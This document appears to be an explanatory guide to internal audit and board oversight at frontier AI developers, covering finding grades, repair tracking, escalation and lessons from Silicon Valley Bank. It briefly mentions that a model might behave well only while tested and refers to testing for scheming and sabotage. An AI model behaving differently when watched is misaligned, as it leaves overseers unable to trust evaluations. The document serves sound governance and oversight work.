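# Internal audit and board oversight of AI developers' safety findings

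## What is internal audit, and what does it do for a board?

Internal audit is a team inside a company that independently checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board of directors, not to the managers whose work it checks. A control is any action people take to manage a risk, such as requiring a second signature on a large bank payment or testing an AI model's hacking skill before each release. Internal audit dates back to the 1930s (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, 2025) and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. The subject became pressing for AI developers on 29 September 2026, when the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants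 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

### The board's problem

Shareholders normally elect a company's board. The board sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace the chief executive, but most of its members don't work at the company and see it only from time to time. According to Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index*, the boards of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies, met 7.1 times on average in 2025, down from 8.1 a decade earlier. About a third met five times or fewer. Independent directors now spend more than 300 hours a year on the role, up from less than 250 ten years ago, according to the National Association of Corporate Directors' *Surveys & Benchmarking*. In that time, which is less than eight working weeks, they have to cover pay, accounts, strategy and the choice of the next chief executive as well as safety.

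Gomez and colleagues put the interval between AI companies' major model releases at roughly 110 days. A board on the average schedule would meet only about twice in that time.

Boards cope partly by dividing the work among committees, small groups of directors who go deeper into one subject. The New York Stock Exchange requires three: one for audit, one for pay and one for nominating directors. The audit committee watches over the accounts and usually over internal audit too, and in Spencer Stuart's count it met 8.1 times a year. Only 11% of the boards had a separate risk committee, and among information technology companies the share was 1%. (The index leaves out companies that were private in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic among them.)

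Directors also learn about the company mostly from the executives they oversee, and more meetings would not change that. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, starts his case for internal audit from this problem in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He writes that executives might tell the board only what they think it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party is responsible for a job that another party carries out and knows far more about.

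In an EY survey of more than 100 directors, which Henderson and Smith describe in *The Effective Board*, 72% put the quality and flow of information from management among the three main drivers of a board's effectiveness. Half called it a strength of their own board, and 39% said it was among the things that most needed improvement. The survey probably understates the problem, since directors can only rate the reports they receive, and a report with the bad news removed may read as well as a complete one. The problem is likely to be worse for AI safety than for accounts. Spencer Stuart found that 59% of audit committee chairs had a financial background, which helps them read a balance sheet but does little to help them assess a report on whether a model would sabotage its operator's code.

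### The auditors and their head

Internal audit gives the board a second source of information, one that managers do not control. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international association that writes the profession's standards, repeats a common description of internal audit as the "eyes and ears" of the board.

The chief audit executive leads the internal audit team. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board authorises this person's appointment and removal, approves the audit plan and budget, and periodically meets the chief audit executive without senior managers present. The recommended minimum is one such meeting a year, though quarterly meetings are better practice. The auditors need unrestricted access to records, staff and property. At least once a year, the chief audit executive must also confirm to the board that the team is still independent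 and report any incident that may have compromised its independence. Each of these rules removes a way for managers to put pressure on auditors. An executive who could dismiss the chief audit executive, cut the team's budget or sit in on every conversation with directors could discourage critical findings without having to censor them.

Internal audit gives the board assurance, an evidence-backed statement that controls work as intended. Auditors compare what they observe with a criterion, which describes how a control should work, and a gap between the two is a finding. At an AI developer, many of the criteria can come from the safety framework, the company's published policy for judging and limiting severe risks from its models. If the company commits in its framework to a particular test before every major release, an auditor can check whether each release had that test. A commitment to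 "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to audit, and the most useful finding may be that nobody has defined "appropriate".

Auditors can also give different levels of assurance. If they have sufficient evidence, they can give what the profession calls reasonable assurance. If they saw only part of the evidence, they should give limited assurance and explain why. A board that does not know which level it has received may be more confident than the evidence justifies.

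Some companies also have a chief risk officer, whose job is easily confused with the chief audit executive's. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. For example, the chief audit executive might report that the method behind the risk figures is flawed, which the people who devised it would have trouble noticing.

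### The three lines

Most listed companies divide this labour according to the three lines model, which the IIA maintains. The first line takes and manages the risk. At an AI developer, it includes the engineers who train a model, add filters against misuse and release it. The second line uses specialist knowledge to oversee the first. It might include a risk team that sets the score at which a model counts as dangerous in cyberattacks and challenges the engineers' reading of the results. Internal audit is the third line and checks both. Its staff might pick five past releases and check whether the required tests were run on the version that customers received, and whether the people who approved each release had seen the full results.

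All three lines work at the same time, and a company may blend the first two, but internal audit must stay separate. Even a strong second line cannot replace it. According to the IIA, people in second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge form part of management's decisions. So if an AI developer's safety team helps decide whether a model is ready for release, it cannot later give the board an independent view of that decision, however honest and able its members are. To stay independent, auditors make no management decisions and do not give assurance on work they are, or recently were, responsible for.

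Schuett acknowledges that the model has critics, though he still bases his proposal on it. It is especially common in finance.

### Testing, auditing and speaking up

AI researchers often use "internal audit" for any check that a company performs on itself, which causes confusion. Schuett uses the narrower corporate meaning. To see the difference, suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks.

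Testers learn what a model can do by giving it hacking tasks and recording how many it completes. An auditor examines how well the company runs those tests by checking whether the testers chose sensible tasks, decided what score would count as dangerous before they saw the results, and reported bad results to their superiors. An auditor can do much of this without using the model. A model can be rated harmless even if the testing process has serious flaws.

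In an outside audit, the auditor works for a separate organisation and can examine either the model or the process. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has done both, though it regards itself as a research organisation and not as an auditor. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. For an earlier OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had examined whether someone could retrain the model until it became dangerous. METR reviewed OpenAI's method and made recommendations from the documentation alone, according to Gomez and colleagues. An outside assessor is more independent of management than any employee can be, but it usually knows the company less well.

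Whistleblowing follows no plan and begins when an employee who has seen something wrong decides to report it, often at some personal risk. Auditors examine areas that nobody has complained about, but a whistleblower may know of a problem they didn't think to look for. Whistleblowing and auditing overlap when the employee takes the concern to the audit team.

### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

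Schuett first made his argument in 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* later accepted the paper. It concerns "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. His premise is that these companies assess risk with immature tools. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning as models grow, there is little historical data, and the field has not settled on good methods. Some assessments will therefore be wrong, but based on the public information he had in 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have a team responsible for identifying them.

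Much of the case concerns the tests that developers run on their own models, and Schuett gives four reasons why these might mislead:

- The company may never have tested for a certain ability. Auditors could examine how it decides what to test and compare its list with those of other developers.
- A laboratory result may not carry over to the real world. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, which would show decision-makers how much weight a result can bear.
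- The people who run the tests are often the people who built the model, and they want to release it. Auditors could sit in on the discussion and challenge a convenient interpretation.
- A model might behave well only because it is under test. Auditors with enough technical skill could look for deception directly.

In their safety frameworks, several developers have promised to pause development or deployment if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause would be expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. An audit team could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company is following its framework in substance or only as a formality.

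Internal audit would also give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and of how well the company manages them. Schuett points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett treats those reports with caution and does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome. Internal audit could also take reports from whistleblowers. Employees might trust a team that does not answer to management, and because the team is still inside the company, they could discuss dangerous technical details without making them public. Schuett concedes that internal auditors do not typically do this.

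Schuett acknowledges that internal audit can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods. The board might then have ordered better methods and a second assessment, delaying the release by weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can serve the company as well as the public, citing Alphabet's loss of about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The comparison is imperfect because Bard's errors embarrassed Google immediately and publicly, whereas the flaws an audit finds may never become apparent, and an executive under pressure from a rival can reasonably expect to get away with them.

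Management can also capture the auditors, because executives can exert informal influence even over a formally independent team. Schuett therefore wants outside assessors as a complement. Internal audit also depends heavily on the skill of individual auditors. Few people know both AI and auditing, so he suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in audit. A lack of technical skill also weakens auditors' independence, because an auditor who cannot follow the technical work has to rely on the engineers to explain it. The engineers then regain some of the control over what the board hears that the board created the audit team to remove.

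The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries, where the studies Schuett cites associate it with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. Companies that pay for a good audit team may also be careful in other ways, so these associations don't establish what the team itself achieved. They are also limited evidence about risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. In a footnote, Schuett raises the possibility, which scholars have discussed for outside audits, that appearing to be audited may add more to a company's legitimacy than the audit itself adds to safety. Still, directors who can ask someone other than management about the risks seem to me better placed than directors who have only management's account.

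### What an audit could cover

Schuett left open what such a team would do from day to day. That question is separate from who should employ the auditors, what they should see and how often they should return. Gomez and colleagues, writing in December 2025 for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact in London, take it up and distinguish three levels: the model, the technical and organisational systems around it, and governance, meaning who decides what and on what information.

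Their method starts with a risk and works back to the controls. For a catastrophic cyberattack by an outsider who misuses the model, auditors would trace the steps that lead to the harm and mark each point where the company relies on a control to stop it. Those points become candidates for audit. The questions below follow from that example, and Gomez and colleagues assigned the ratings.

| Level | A question auditors could answer | Cost | How fast assurance goes stale | Friction with releases |
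|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the company's tests reveal dangerous hacking skill before release? | High | Fast | High |
| Systems | Does monitoring catch customers who use the model for cyberattacks? | Medium | At a medium pace | Medium |
| Governance | Did the people who approved the release weigh the results of the hacking tests? | Low | Slowly | Low |

Model-level work costs the most because it needs scarce specialists, secure access and repeated tests. A sample audit plan in the paper sets aside 100 days for the hacking tests and another 100 for the filters that block harmful answers. The results also go out of date quickly, since attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and the company keeps changing the model. At the systems level, auditors can use established methods from information technology and cybersecurity, and the systems they examine change mostly when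 the company decides to change them. Governance audits rely largely on interviews and documents. Gomez and colleagues rate their results as the most durable because companies seldom change who has authority over what.

These ratings are judgements, and the last one may be too generous for this industry. The same paper mentions that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and warns that such growth can change a company's risks well before the next scheduled audit. A map of who may stop a release could soon be out of date at a company growing that fast.

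No level is enough by itself. A sound audit of the model doesn't protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. An audit of monitoring can show whether the company would notice an attack on its filters, but not how often such attacks succeed. Developers already pay outsiders for a good deal of work on the model. Besides METR, Gomez and colleagues name Apollo Research, which tests for scheming and deception, and Irregular, which tests for offensive cyber skills. Security certificates cover part of the systems. The paper found little evidence in 2025 that anyone was giving assurance about company-wide governance or about developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks, so an internal audit team would probably add most there.

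That is also the easiest place to begin, and a company could be tempted to stop there. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and the attackers got in through them. An auditor who read only the policies might have found nothing to report.

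## How are audit findings graded and followed until they are fixed?

An audit finding makes an AI developer safer only if someone fixes the underlying fault, so auditors have to track each finding long after they report it. A hypothetical company can illustrate the stages. The company promises in its safety framework to test every major model for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, before release. It tested a new model in January, and the results were reassuring. Its engineers then trained the model for three more weeks to improve its coding and released the updated version in February without repeating the tests. The auditors noticed because the version number in the test report did not match the one customers were using.

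### From a gap to a finding

Auditors need a criterion to judge the mismatch by before they can call it a finding under the IIA's Standards, which took effect on 9 January 2025 according to Protiviti's *Understanding the Global Internal Audit Standards*. Standard 13.4 requires them to use the company's own criteria if those are adequate, and otherwise to settle on better ones with the board or senior managers. Here the framework is vague enough that an engineer could argue in good faith that the January tests kept the promise to test "every major model". The auditors would want the criterion to cover the exact version that the company releases. It is best to agree on this before the audit starts, because managers who have seen an unfavourable result have a reason to prefer the looser reading.

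Under Standard 14.2, the auditors next establish the actual state of affairs, which the IIA calls the condition. In this case, the company released a version that nobody had tested.

Auditors then look for the cause, and Standard 14.3 requires them to work with management on this where possible. The usual method is to keep asking why. The testers did not rerun the tests because they did not know that training had resumed. They did not know because the release checklist had an item for whether the tests were complete but none for which version they covered. Whoever wrote the checklist had assumed that training always stops before testing begins. Auditors who stopped at the first answer might have recommended a reminder to keep the testers informed, but fixing the last cause requires a change to the release process itself.

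The record should also state the consequence. Nobody knows whether the version on sale has the capabilities that the framework treats as dangerous. The directors' confident belief, based on the January results, is about a model that the company never sold.

### Choosing a grade

Auditors consider how likely the harm from a finding is and how large its impact would be, then rank the finding using a method set by the chief audit executive. The most common scale is high, medium and low. *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, a December 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, defines a high finding as one that exposes the organisation to a risk it cannot accept, such as a probable breach of the law or a serious breakdown in operations. A medium finding could become high if nobody deals with it, and a low finding is a minor or isolated problem.

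The guide gives the example of a department that pays suppliers' bills. Staff are supposed to match each bill against the order and the delivery record, but they often skip this to save time. The guide suggests grading this finding as high because the shortcut could let through costly mistakes or fraud. The auditors do not need to find a fraudulent payment before giving this grade.

The guide recommends grading findings on at least three levels, but warns that a ten-level scale would lead to pointless arguments over the exact number. The board should agree to the definition of a significant finding. Findings graded high get shorter deadlines and perhaps direct oversight by senior managers, while those graded low can wait for routine maintenance. Boards often ask the responsible manager to present the repair plan for a high finding.

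The invented company uses four grades. A critical finding, one step above high, goes to the board at once and has a 30-day deadline. The auditors grade the missing tests as critical.

### Two established ladders

Most companies write their own scales for grading internal audit findings, but two American systems fix both the grades and their consequences. One applies to listed companies' controls over their accounts. The securities regulator and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes the rules for those companies' outside auditors, define its terms. The other applies to banks. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, rewrote it in a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026.

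| System | Grade | Meaning | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Control deficiency | A control would not prevent or catch an error in the accounts in time | The outside auditor tells management in writing |
| Company accounts | Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee the accounts | The outside auditor also tells the audit committee in writing |
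| Company accounts | Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material error will get through | The company must disclose it publicly and cannot call its controls effective |
| Banks | Supervisory observation | A weakness that falls short of the next grade | Nothing compulsory |
| Banks | Matter requiring attention | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or a breach of banking law | The matter goes to the board, and the bank must correct it |
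| Banks | Unsafe or unsound practice | An imprudent practice that is likely to cause such harm, or already has | Regulators can order the bank to stop, fine it or end its deposit insurance |

The Federal Reserve did not join the 2026 rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Fed divides the middle grade into "matters requiring attention" and the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention". It dropped a milder category, observations, to focus banks on these two, according to RegAlert's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*.

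Both systems grade findings by what could happen, so a company can have a material weakness even if its accounts contain no errors. In both, the top grade also has consequences that managers cannot prevent. For example, investors learn of a material weakness even if the chief executive thinks it is unimportant. By contrast, when an internal auditor rates a finding "critical", managers have to do only what the board has decided that rating requires.

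The systems differ in how much they make public. A matter requiring attention is normally confidential, so depositors cannot react to it. A bank can leave one unfixed without automatically moving to a more serious grade, because under the new rule failing to fix it is not by itself an unsafe practice.

### Why AI findings are harder to grade

Auditors usually grade a finding by combining likelihood with impact, but for the gravest AI risks the likelihood is close to guesswork. Suppose the untested model could contribute to a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year if the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, and $100 million if it is 1 in 100. Auditors of a payments department could estimate its error rate by checking a few hundred bills, but there are no past disasters of this kind from which to estimate the chance of one.

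Bank regulators have a milder form of the same difficulty because they can reason from many past bank failures. Several commenters on the 2026 rule wanted examiners to quantify the probability and size of the harm. The OCC and FDIC refused because such figures would give "a false sense of precision", and they require examiners to rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning" instead.

Evidence about AI models is often weak as well, and in the example the problem is that evidence is missing. The vice-president for research can truthfully tell the board that there is no sign the released model is dangerous, because nobody has looked. Standard 14.1 partly covers this case by requiring auditors who cannot obtain relevant evidence to decide whether to report that as a finding. Such a finding is still awkward to grade, since the harm might be zero.

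Bank regulators have recently moved away from findings of this kind. In April 2026, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) gave the Federal Reserve's examiners new instructions. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), examiners should now concentrate on material financial risks and give less attention to "processes, procedures, and documentation" that pose no such risk. Critics of a similar rule from the OCC and FDIC objected that poor procedures can give early warning of financial trouble, but the two agencies replied that this did not match their experience. The argument for examining procedures is stronger in AI than in banking, because a skipped test may be the only warning before a release.

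A borrowed scale could also overlook harm to the public. The OCC and FDIC define material harm as harm to the bank's own finances, apart from breaches of law. One commenter pointed out that a large bank could cause a problem without suffering much from it. Similarly, if an AI developer's model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the developer may lose little money, and a scale based only on the company's objectives could rate the risk as medium. Directors who want harm to the public to count have to include it in the scale's definitions.

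AI developers have no agreed severity scale, so "critical" at one company may correspond to "medium" at another. Grades can also go out of date. Gomez and colleagues describe how quickly one threat changed in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. The same gap in the company's monitoring for such attacks might have deserved a medium grade in summer and a high one by winter.

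A developer can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance that certain failures are critical whatever the estimated likelihood of harm, such as releasing a model without a test that the safety framework requires. This rule will sometimes be too strict, for instance when engineers changed only the layout of the model's answers. The company could allow exceptions, but managers could then negotiate over them.

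### How managers can bargain a grade down

Auditors are supposed to discuss grades with the managers concerned, who know their systems better and can correct the auditors' mistakes. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises auditors to resolve differences before they issue the report, with the aim of agreeing on the grade. This lets managers bargain. They would like a lower grade because it brings a later deadline and fewer people see the finding, while the auditors would like a cooperative manager and a finished report. If a manager offers to accept a finding in return for a "medium" grade, both sides can consider the deal reasonable.

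The vice-president in the example might argue that three weeks of extra training could hardly have changed the model's abilities, but this is a claim about likelihood that only the missing tests could check. She might also argue that the company's filters would block dangerous answers anyway. Auditors call this a compensating control, and it can justify a lower grade, but they should test the filters before they accept it. The OCC and FDIC give an example where such an argument would probably fail. If a bank runs software that no longer gets security updates, controls elsewhere may not make up for it, because attackers so often use that kind of weakness.

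She could also propose splitting the finding into an incomplete checklist, a missed message to the testers and an outdated test report, each of which would look minor by itself. Or she could order a quick partial repair before the report appears. Under Standard 15.1 the auditors must acknowledge any action that management has already begun, and it is then easy to grade the finding as if the work were complete.

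Written definitions help, because the two sides can then argue about whether the facts fit the definition. Standard 14.4 also requires a set procedure for disagreements over recommendations and repair plans, and each side can attach a formal statement to the report. The record could also keep the auditors' first grade, the reason for any change, and the name of the person who asked for it, so that directors would soon notice if findings were regularly downgraded from critical to medium in the week before a report.

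Someone with enough authority can also change the grading scale itself. After the Federal Reserve adopted new principles in autumn 2025, its supervisors closed or downgraded "a number of" existing findings to match them, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reported in March that the OCC had begun a similar review of its outstanding findings. The regulators argue that a long list of minor findings distracts banks from serious ones, which may well be true. But these changes can reduce the number of open findings without any problem being fixed. If an AI developer revises its scale, the board should ask to see the old and new grades side by side.

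### Plan, repair and retest

Once the grade is settled, the auditors either recommend a repair or ask managers to propose one. In the example, they recommend that the company run the full tests on the version now on sale and change its release system to block any version without a matching test report. Management agrees, and managers rather than the auditors are responsible for doing the work.

Under Standard 15.1, the final report must name the people responsible for each repair and give a planned completion date. The auditors issued this finding on 2 March, and the vice-president for research is responsible for repairing it by 1 April. A good plan also includes a test of completion. "Improve version control" has no clear end point, so a manager could declare it finished after one meeting. Here the plan requires a set of results for the version on sale and a trial in which someone tries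 to release an untested version and fails.

When the owner reports that the work is complete, the auditors check it. Standard 15.2 requires them to ask about progress, carry out follow-up assessments according to the risk, and track the status of every repair in a system. An email with a copy of the new checklist may be enough for a low finding, but for a critical one the auditors should repeat the trial themselves and read the new test results. If those results show a dangerous ability, the company has a much larger problem, even though the original finding may be closer to repair.

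Opinions differ on how long a finding should stay open after it is repaired. Bank examiners have often kept findings open until the bank could show that the repair had lasted. The OCC and FDIC criticise this practice because it inflates the number of open findings and diverts directors' attention to work the bank has already finished. Gomez and colleagues see more need for repeated checks at AI developers, where a repair can stop working as models change. They suggest auditing the same area every three or six months after a major control failure, so that the company knows the repair still holds before it makes further changes. A tracking system can address both concerns by giving a separate status to repairs that work but have not yet proved durable. The block on untested versions could move to that status after the trial and close after two normal releases.

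Banks also use internal auditors to confirm that they have made the fixes their regulator demanded. The Federal Reserve recently revised its guidance on when examiners should rely on the auditors' conclusions, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Relying on auditors saves examiners work, but only if the audit team is good.

If managers miss the deadline, the auditors must obtain an explanation, record it and take it to the chief audit executive, who must judge whether senior managers have, "by delay or inaction", accepted a risk greater than the company tolerates. A manager who repeatedly asks for more time may therefore have, in effect, refused to fix the problem.

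### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, is a hard test of how much grading and tracking can achieve. When the bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, government examiners had already documented and graded many of its weaknesses and reported them to the bank. The findings of the bank's internal auditors are not public. Examiners have legal powers that internal auditors lack, so one might expect a bank to fix the problems they report faster.

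In April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, led by its vice chair Michael Barr. The review lists 31 findings that were open on the day the bank failed, not counting four about consumer protection. Reuters reported that this was three times the average for a bank of its size. Twelve of the 31 required immediate attention, and one of those, about repairing known vulnerabilities in the bank's computer systems, had been open for two years and nine months. The oldest open finding dated from June 2019.

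Three of the urgent findings, all from May 2022, were about the bank's board, risk management and internal audit, the same groups that should have pressed for repairs inside the bank. The examiners concluded that the board had not made senior managers build risk controls to match the bank's size, and that internal audit had failed to cover the risk team properly. A second examination that autumn found material weaknesses in how the auditors assessed risks and carried out their work.

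The bank's assets had also grown by 198% between 2019 and 2021, against a median of 33% at 19 similar banks, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. Controls that had been adequate in 2019 no longer were. Of the 31 findings, 16 dated from the end of May 2022 or later, and the bank might not have had time to fix all of those even with great effort.

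The Federal Reserve's account shows that the supervisors themselves were slow to act on the older findings. From 2017 to 2021 they rated the bank "satisfactory" overall every year, even as findings accumulated. In autumn 2021 a new team considered rating its governance "deficient", but the team and its superiors decided that they did not have enough support for it, partly because their predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. Supervisors issued the lower rating in August 2022, which created a presumption that they would follow it with an agreement committing the bank to repairs. That agreement was still a draft when the bank failed seven months after the rating.

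Investigators disagree about why the supervisors were so slow. In interviews for Barr's review, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) instead emphasized a supervisory approach that had not kept up with the bank's risks. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) noted the difference and argued that, if the inspector general was right, weakening banks' procedural protections because of Barr's review would be a mistake. The GAO found that the steps from a low-level concern to an enforcement action were often unclear, which may have caused delay. These explanations can all be partly true, and in each of them supervisors knew about serious problems for months or years but had no fixed point at which they had to act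 more forcefully.

Fixing all 31 findings would not necessarily have saved the bank. Thirteen of them concerned technology, data or information security, which did not cause the collapse. The bank held securities that had lost value as interest rates rose, and its customers were withdrawing their money. On 1 December 2022 the bank's supervisors told their own leaders in a memo that clients had withdrawn $49 billion that year, and that the bank could face heavy losses if it had to sell its securities. Only one finding dealt directly with interest rates. It concerned the bank's modelling of that risk, had the less urgent of the two grades, and was less than four months old. Six findings about how the bank managed its supply of cash were more relevant, and they were 16 months old when it failed.

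The OCC and FDIC conclude that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. They argue that their new standard would have let examiners act in 2022 on the danger of rising rates, though examiners could and did issue findings under the old standard too. Barr's review puts more emphasis on follow-up, and faults supervisors for not making sure that the bank fixed its problems quickly enough. For the same reasons, a board that reads audit reports needs to pick out the few findings that could ruin the company, and it needs a date after which an open finding leads to a stronger response than another reminder.

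The Federal Reserve has since ordered a new outside review and, in *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, describes Barr's review as quick and limited in scope. As of July 2026, the contractor had reportedly asked for two extensions, according to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

### What the board should see

At the invented AI developer, the audit that found the missing tests also produced four other findings, two high and two medium. By the board meeting on 15 September, the company has fixed all four, and management's slide for the directors shows "80% of findings closed" in large type.

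The figure is correct, since four of the five findings are closed, but it counts a missing set of minutes the same as a model that nobody tested. Suppose the company gives a critical finding a weight of 8, a high one 4 and a medium one 2. The five findings then weigh 8 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 20, and the four closed ones weigh 12, so the company has closed 60% by weight.

Weighting improves the figure but does not make it a measurement of risk. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the same repairs would come to 67%. With a weight of 16 for the critical finding and the others unchanged, they would come to 43%. Nobody can show that one of these sets is right, and managers may come to favour the one that makes their progress look best. The Institute of Internal Auditors makes a similar point about an audit's overall verdict, where a single high finding may outweigh several low ones. Directors can use a percentage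 to follow a trend, but they also need the register it is calculated from.

| Finding | Grade | Owner | Age on 15 September, or time to close | First due date | Extensions | Missed dates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous-capability tests on the released version | Critical | Vice-president for research | 197 days | 1 April | 2 | 1 | Open |
| Former contractors could still copy the model's weights | High | Head of security | 53 days | 1 May | 0 | 0 | Closed after retest |
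| Nobody read misuse alerts at weekends | High | Head of monitoring | 88 days | 1 May | 1 | 0 | Closed after retest |
| Release meetings had no minutes | Medium | Chief of staff | 28 days | 1 July | 0 | 0 | Closed |
| Incident staff had missed their yearly training | Medium | Head of personnel | 102 days | 1 July | 0 | 0 | Closed |

The top row contains almost everything the directors need to discuss. The finding with the shortest deadline has been open the longest. The vice-president requested each extension before the current deadline passed, first to 1 June and then to 1 September, so the register shows only one missed date, from two weeks ago. Measured from the first due date, the repair is 167 days late. Directors could not see the full delay if new dates overwrote old ones, so the first due date should never change.

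The directors should also ask who approved the extensions, during which customers have continued to use the untested version. If the vice-president's superior approved them, the deadline was never much of a constraint. A stricter company would let managers extend the deadline for a medium finding once on their own. It would send every extension for a critical finding to the board safety committee, with a written reason and an explanation of what will protect the public in the meantime.

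At the industry's usual pace of releases, the company would probably have replaced the model by now or be about to. Managers could then propose closing the finding because the model is no longer on sale. But withdrawing the model would fix at most half of the problem, because the release system would still accept an untested version and the next model could reach customers in the same way. The auditors should therefore attach the finding to the release process, so that it stays open after the company retires the model.

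After two extensions, the vice-president tells the chief audit executive that the company will neither run the tests nor build the block. She says that customers have used the model for seven months without a known incident and that the work would delay its successor. The chief executive agrees.

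## What happens when management declines a recommendation?

A recommendation is declined when management decides not to make the recommended repair, as when the vice-president and the chief executive refuse to run the missing tests or build the block. Managers sometimes have good reasons to decline. Suppose the auditors at the same company also recommend that two engineers approve every change to the filters that block harmful answers. The head of security replies that one engineer may have to change a filter alone during an attack at three in the morning, and proposes that a second engineer review such changes the next day. Under the IIA's Standards, auditors can accept an alternative plan if they find it as good as their own, and track that plan instead. They should also weigh a repair's costs against its benefits, so they have a reason to withdraw a recommendation if a manager shows that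 the repair would cost more than it is worth.

The vice-president has offered no alternative. Her reasons may still be good, but someone who is not also responsible for releasing a model should judge them.

### Turning a refusal into a decision

Managers can also decline a recommendation by letting the deadline pass without replying. A year later, nobody may be able to tell who knew about the risk or why the company didn't reduce it. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to tolerate a risk instead of reducing it. The IIA advises auditors to record the risk, why it concerns them, management's reason for not acting, who accepted the risk and the date of the discussion.

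The advice does not specify how senior that person must be. The vice-president is a poor choice for a critical finding because she is responsible for releasing the next model on time, and most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. A company could let vice-presidents accept the risk of leaving medium findings unresolved, require the chief executive's approval for high ones, and reserve critical ones for the board safety committee.

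Boards should ask for two things that are not on the IIA's list. The first is a description of the safeguards that will protect people while the fault remains, such as having staff read every alert about hacking within an hour or stopping new customers from using the model to run code. The second is an expiry date. At a company that replaces its main model every few months, an acceptance should lapse no later than the next release, so that a decision about one model doesn't extend to successors nobody had considered.

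The auditors' disagreement should also reach the directors in the auditors' own words. If the vice-president summarises it, the directors again depend on the person whose decision they are checking.

### How the disagreement reaches the board

Standard 11.5 sets out the order of escalation. The chief audit executive first hears the responsible manager's view and tries to agree on a new plan. If they cannot agree, and the chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted more risk than the company tolerates, the next step is a discussion with senior management. If senior managers do not resolve the matter, the chief audit executive must take it to the board, which decides how to deal with management.

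According to the IIA, it is "not the responsibility of the chief audit executive to resolve the risk". Ordering the tests would be a management decision, which independent auditors cannot make. The chief audit executive's job is therefore done once the directors have the facts, even if the directors then make a bad decision.

In the example, the vice-president declines on 16 September and the chief audit executive sees the chief executive two days later. The chief executive's support for her does not settle the matter, because the risk is as high as before. The standard sets no deadlines for these steps, so the company's procedure should set them. Without them, senior managers could keep discussing the matter until the next model is on sale.

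The test for escalating a risk has become more exact. The IIA's *Standard 2600*, which took effect in 2017, called for escalation when a risk "may be unacceptable to the organization". The present rule applies when a risk exceeds the company's risk appetite or tolerance, roughly the amount of risk it has decided to bear. If the board has never written that amount down, executives can always reply that the risk is within it. The invented company has at least a partial answer to that reply, because its grading scale allows 30 days for a critical finding and this one has been open for more than 200.

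### The notice to the board

The chief audit executive sends the board safety committee one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 22 September |
| Decision needed by | 13 October, a week before the planned release of the next model |
| Finding | In February the company released a version of its model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities. The release system would accept another untested version today. |
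| Grade and age | Critical, open for 204 days |
| Recommended repair | Run the full tests on the version on sale. Block any version that has no matching test report. |
| Management's decision | Declined both on 16 September, after two extensions |
| Management's reasons | Customers have used the model for seven months without a known incident. The work would delay the next model by an estimated three weeks. |
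| Who accepts the risk | The chief executive, at the request of the vice-president for research |
| Safeguards in the meantime | Filters block some harmful answers, but the auditors have not tested them on this version. Nothing prevents another untested release. |
| Expiry date | Management proposed none |
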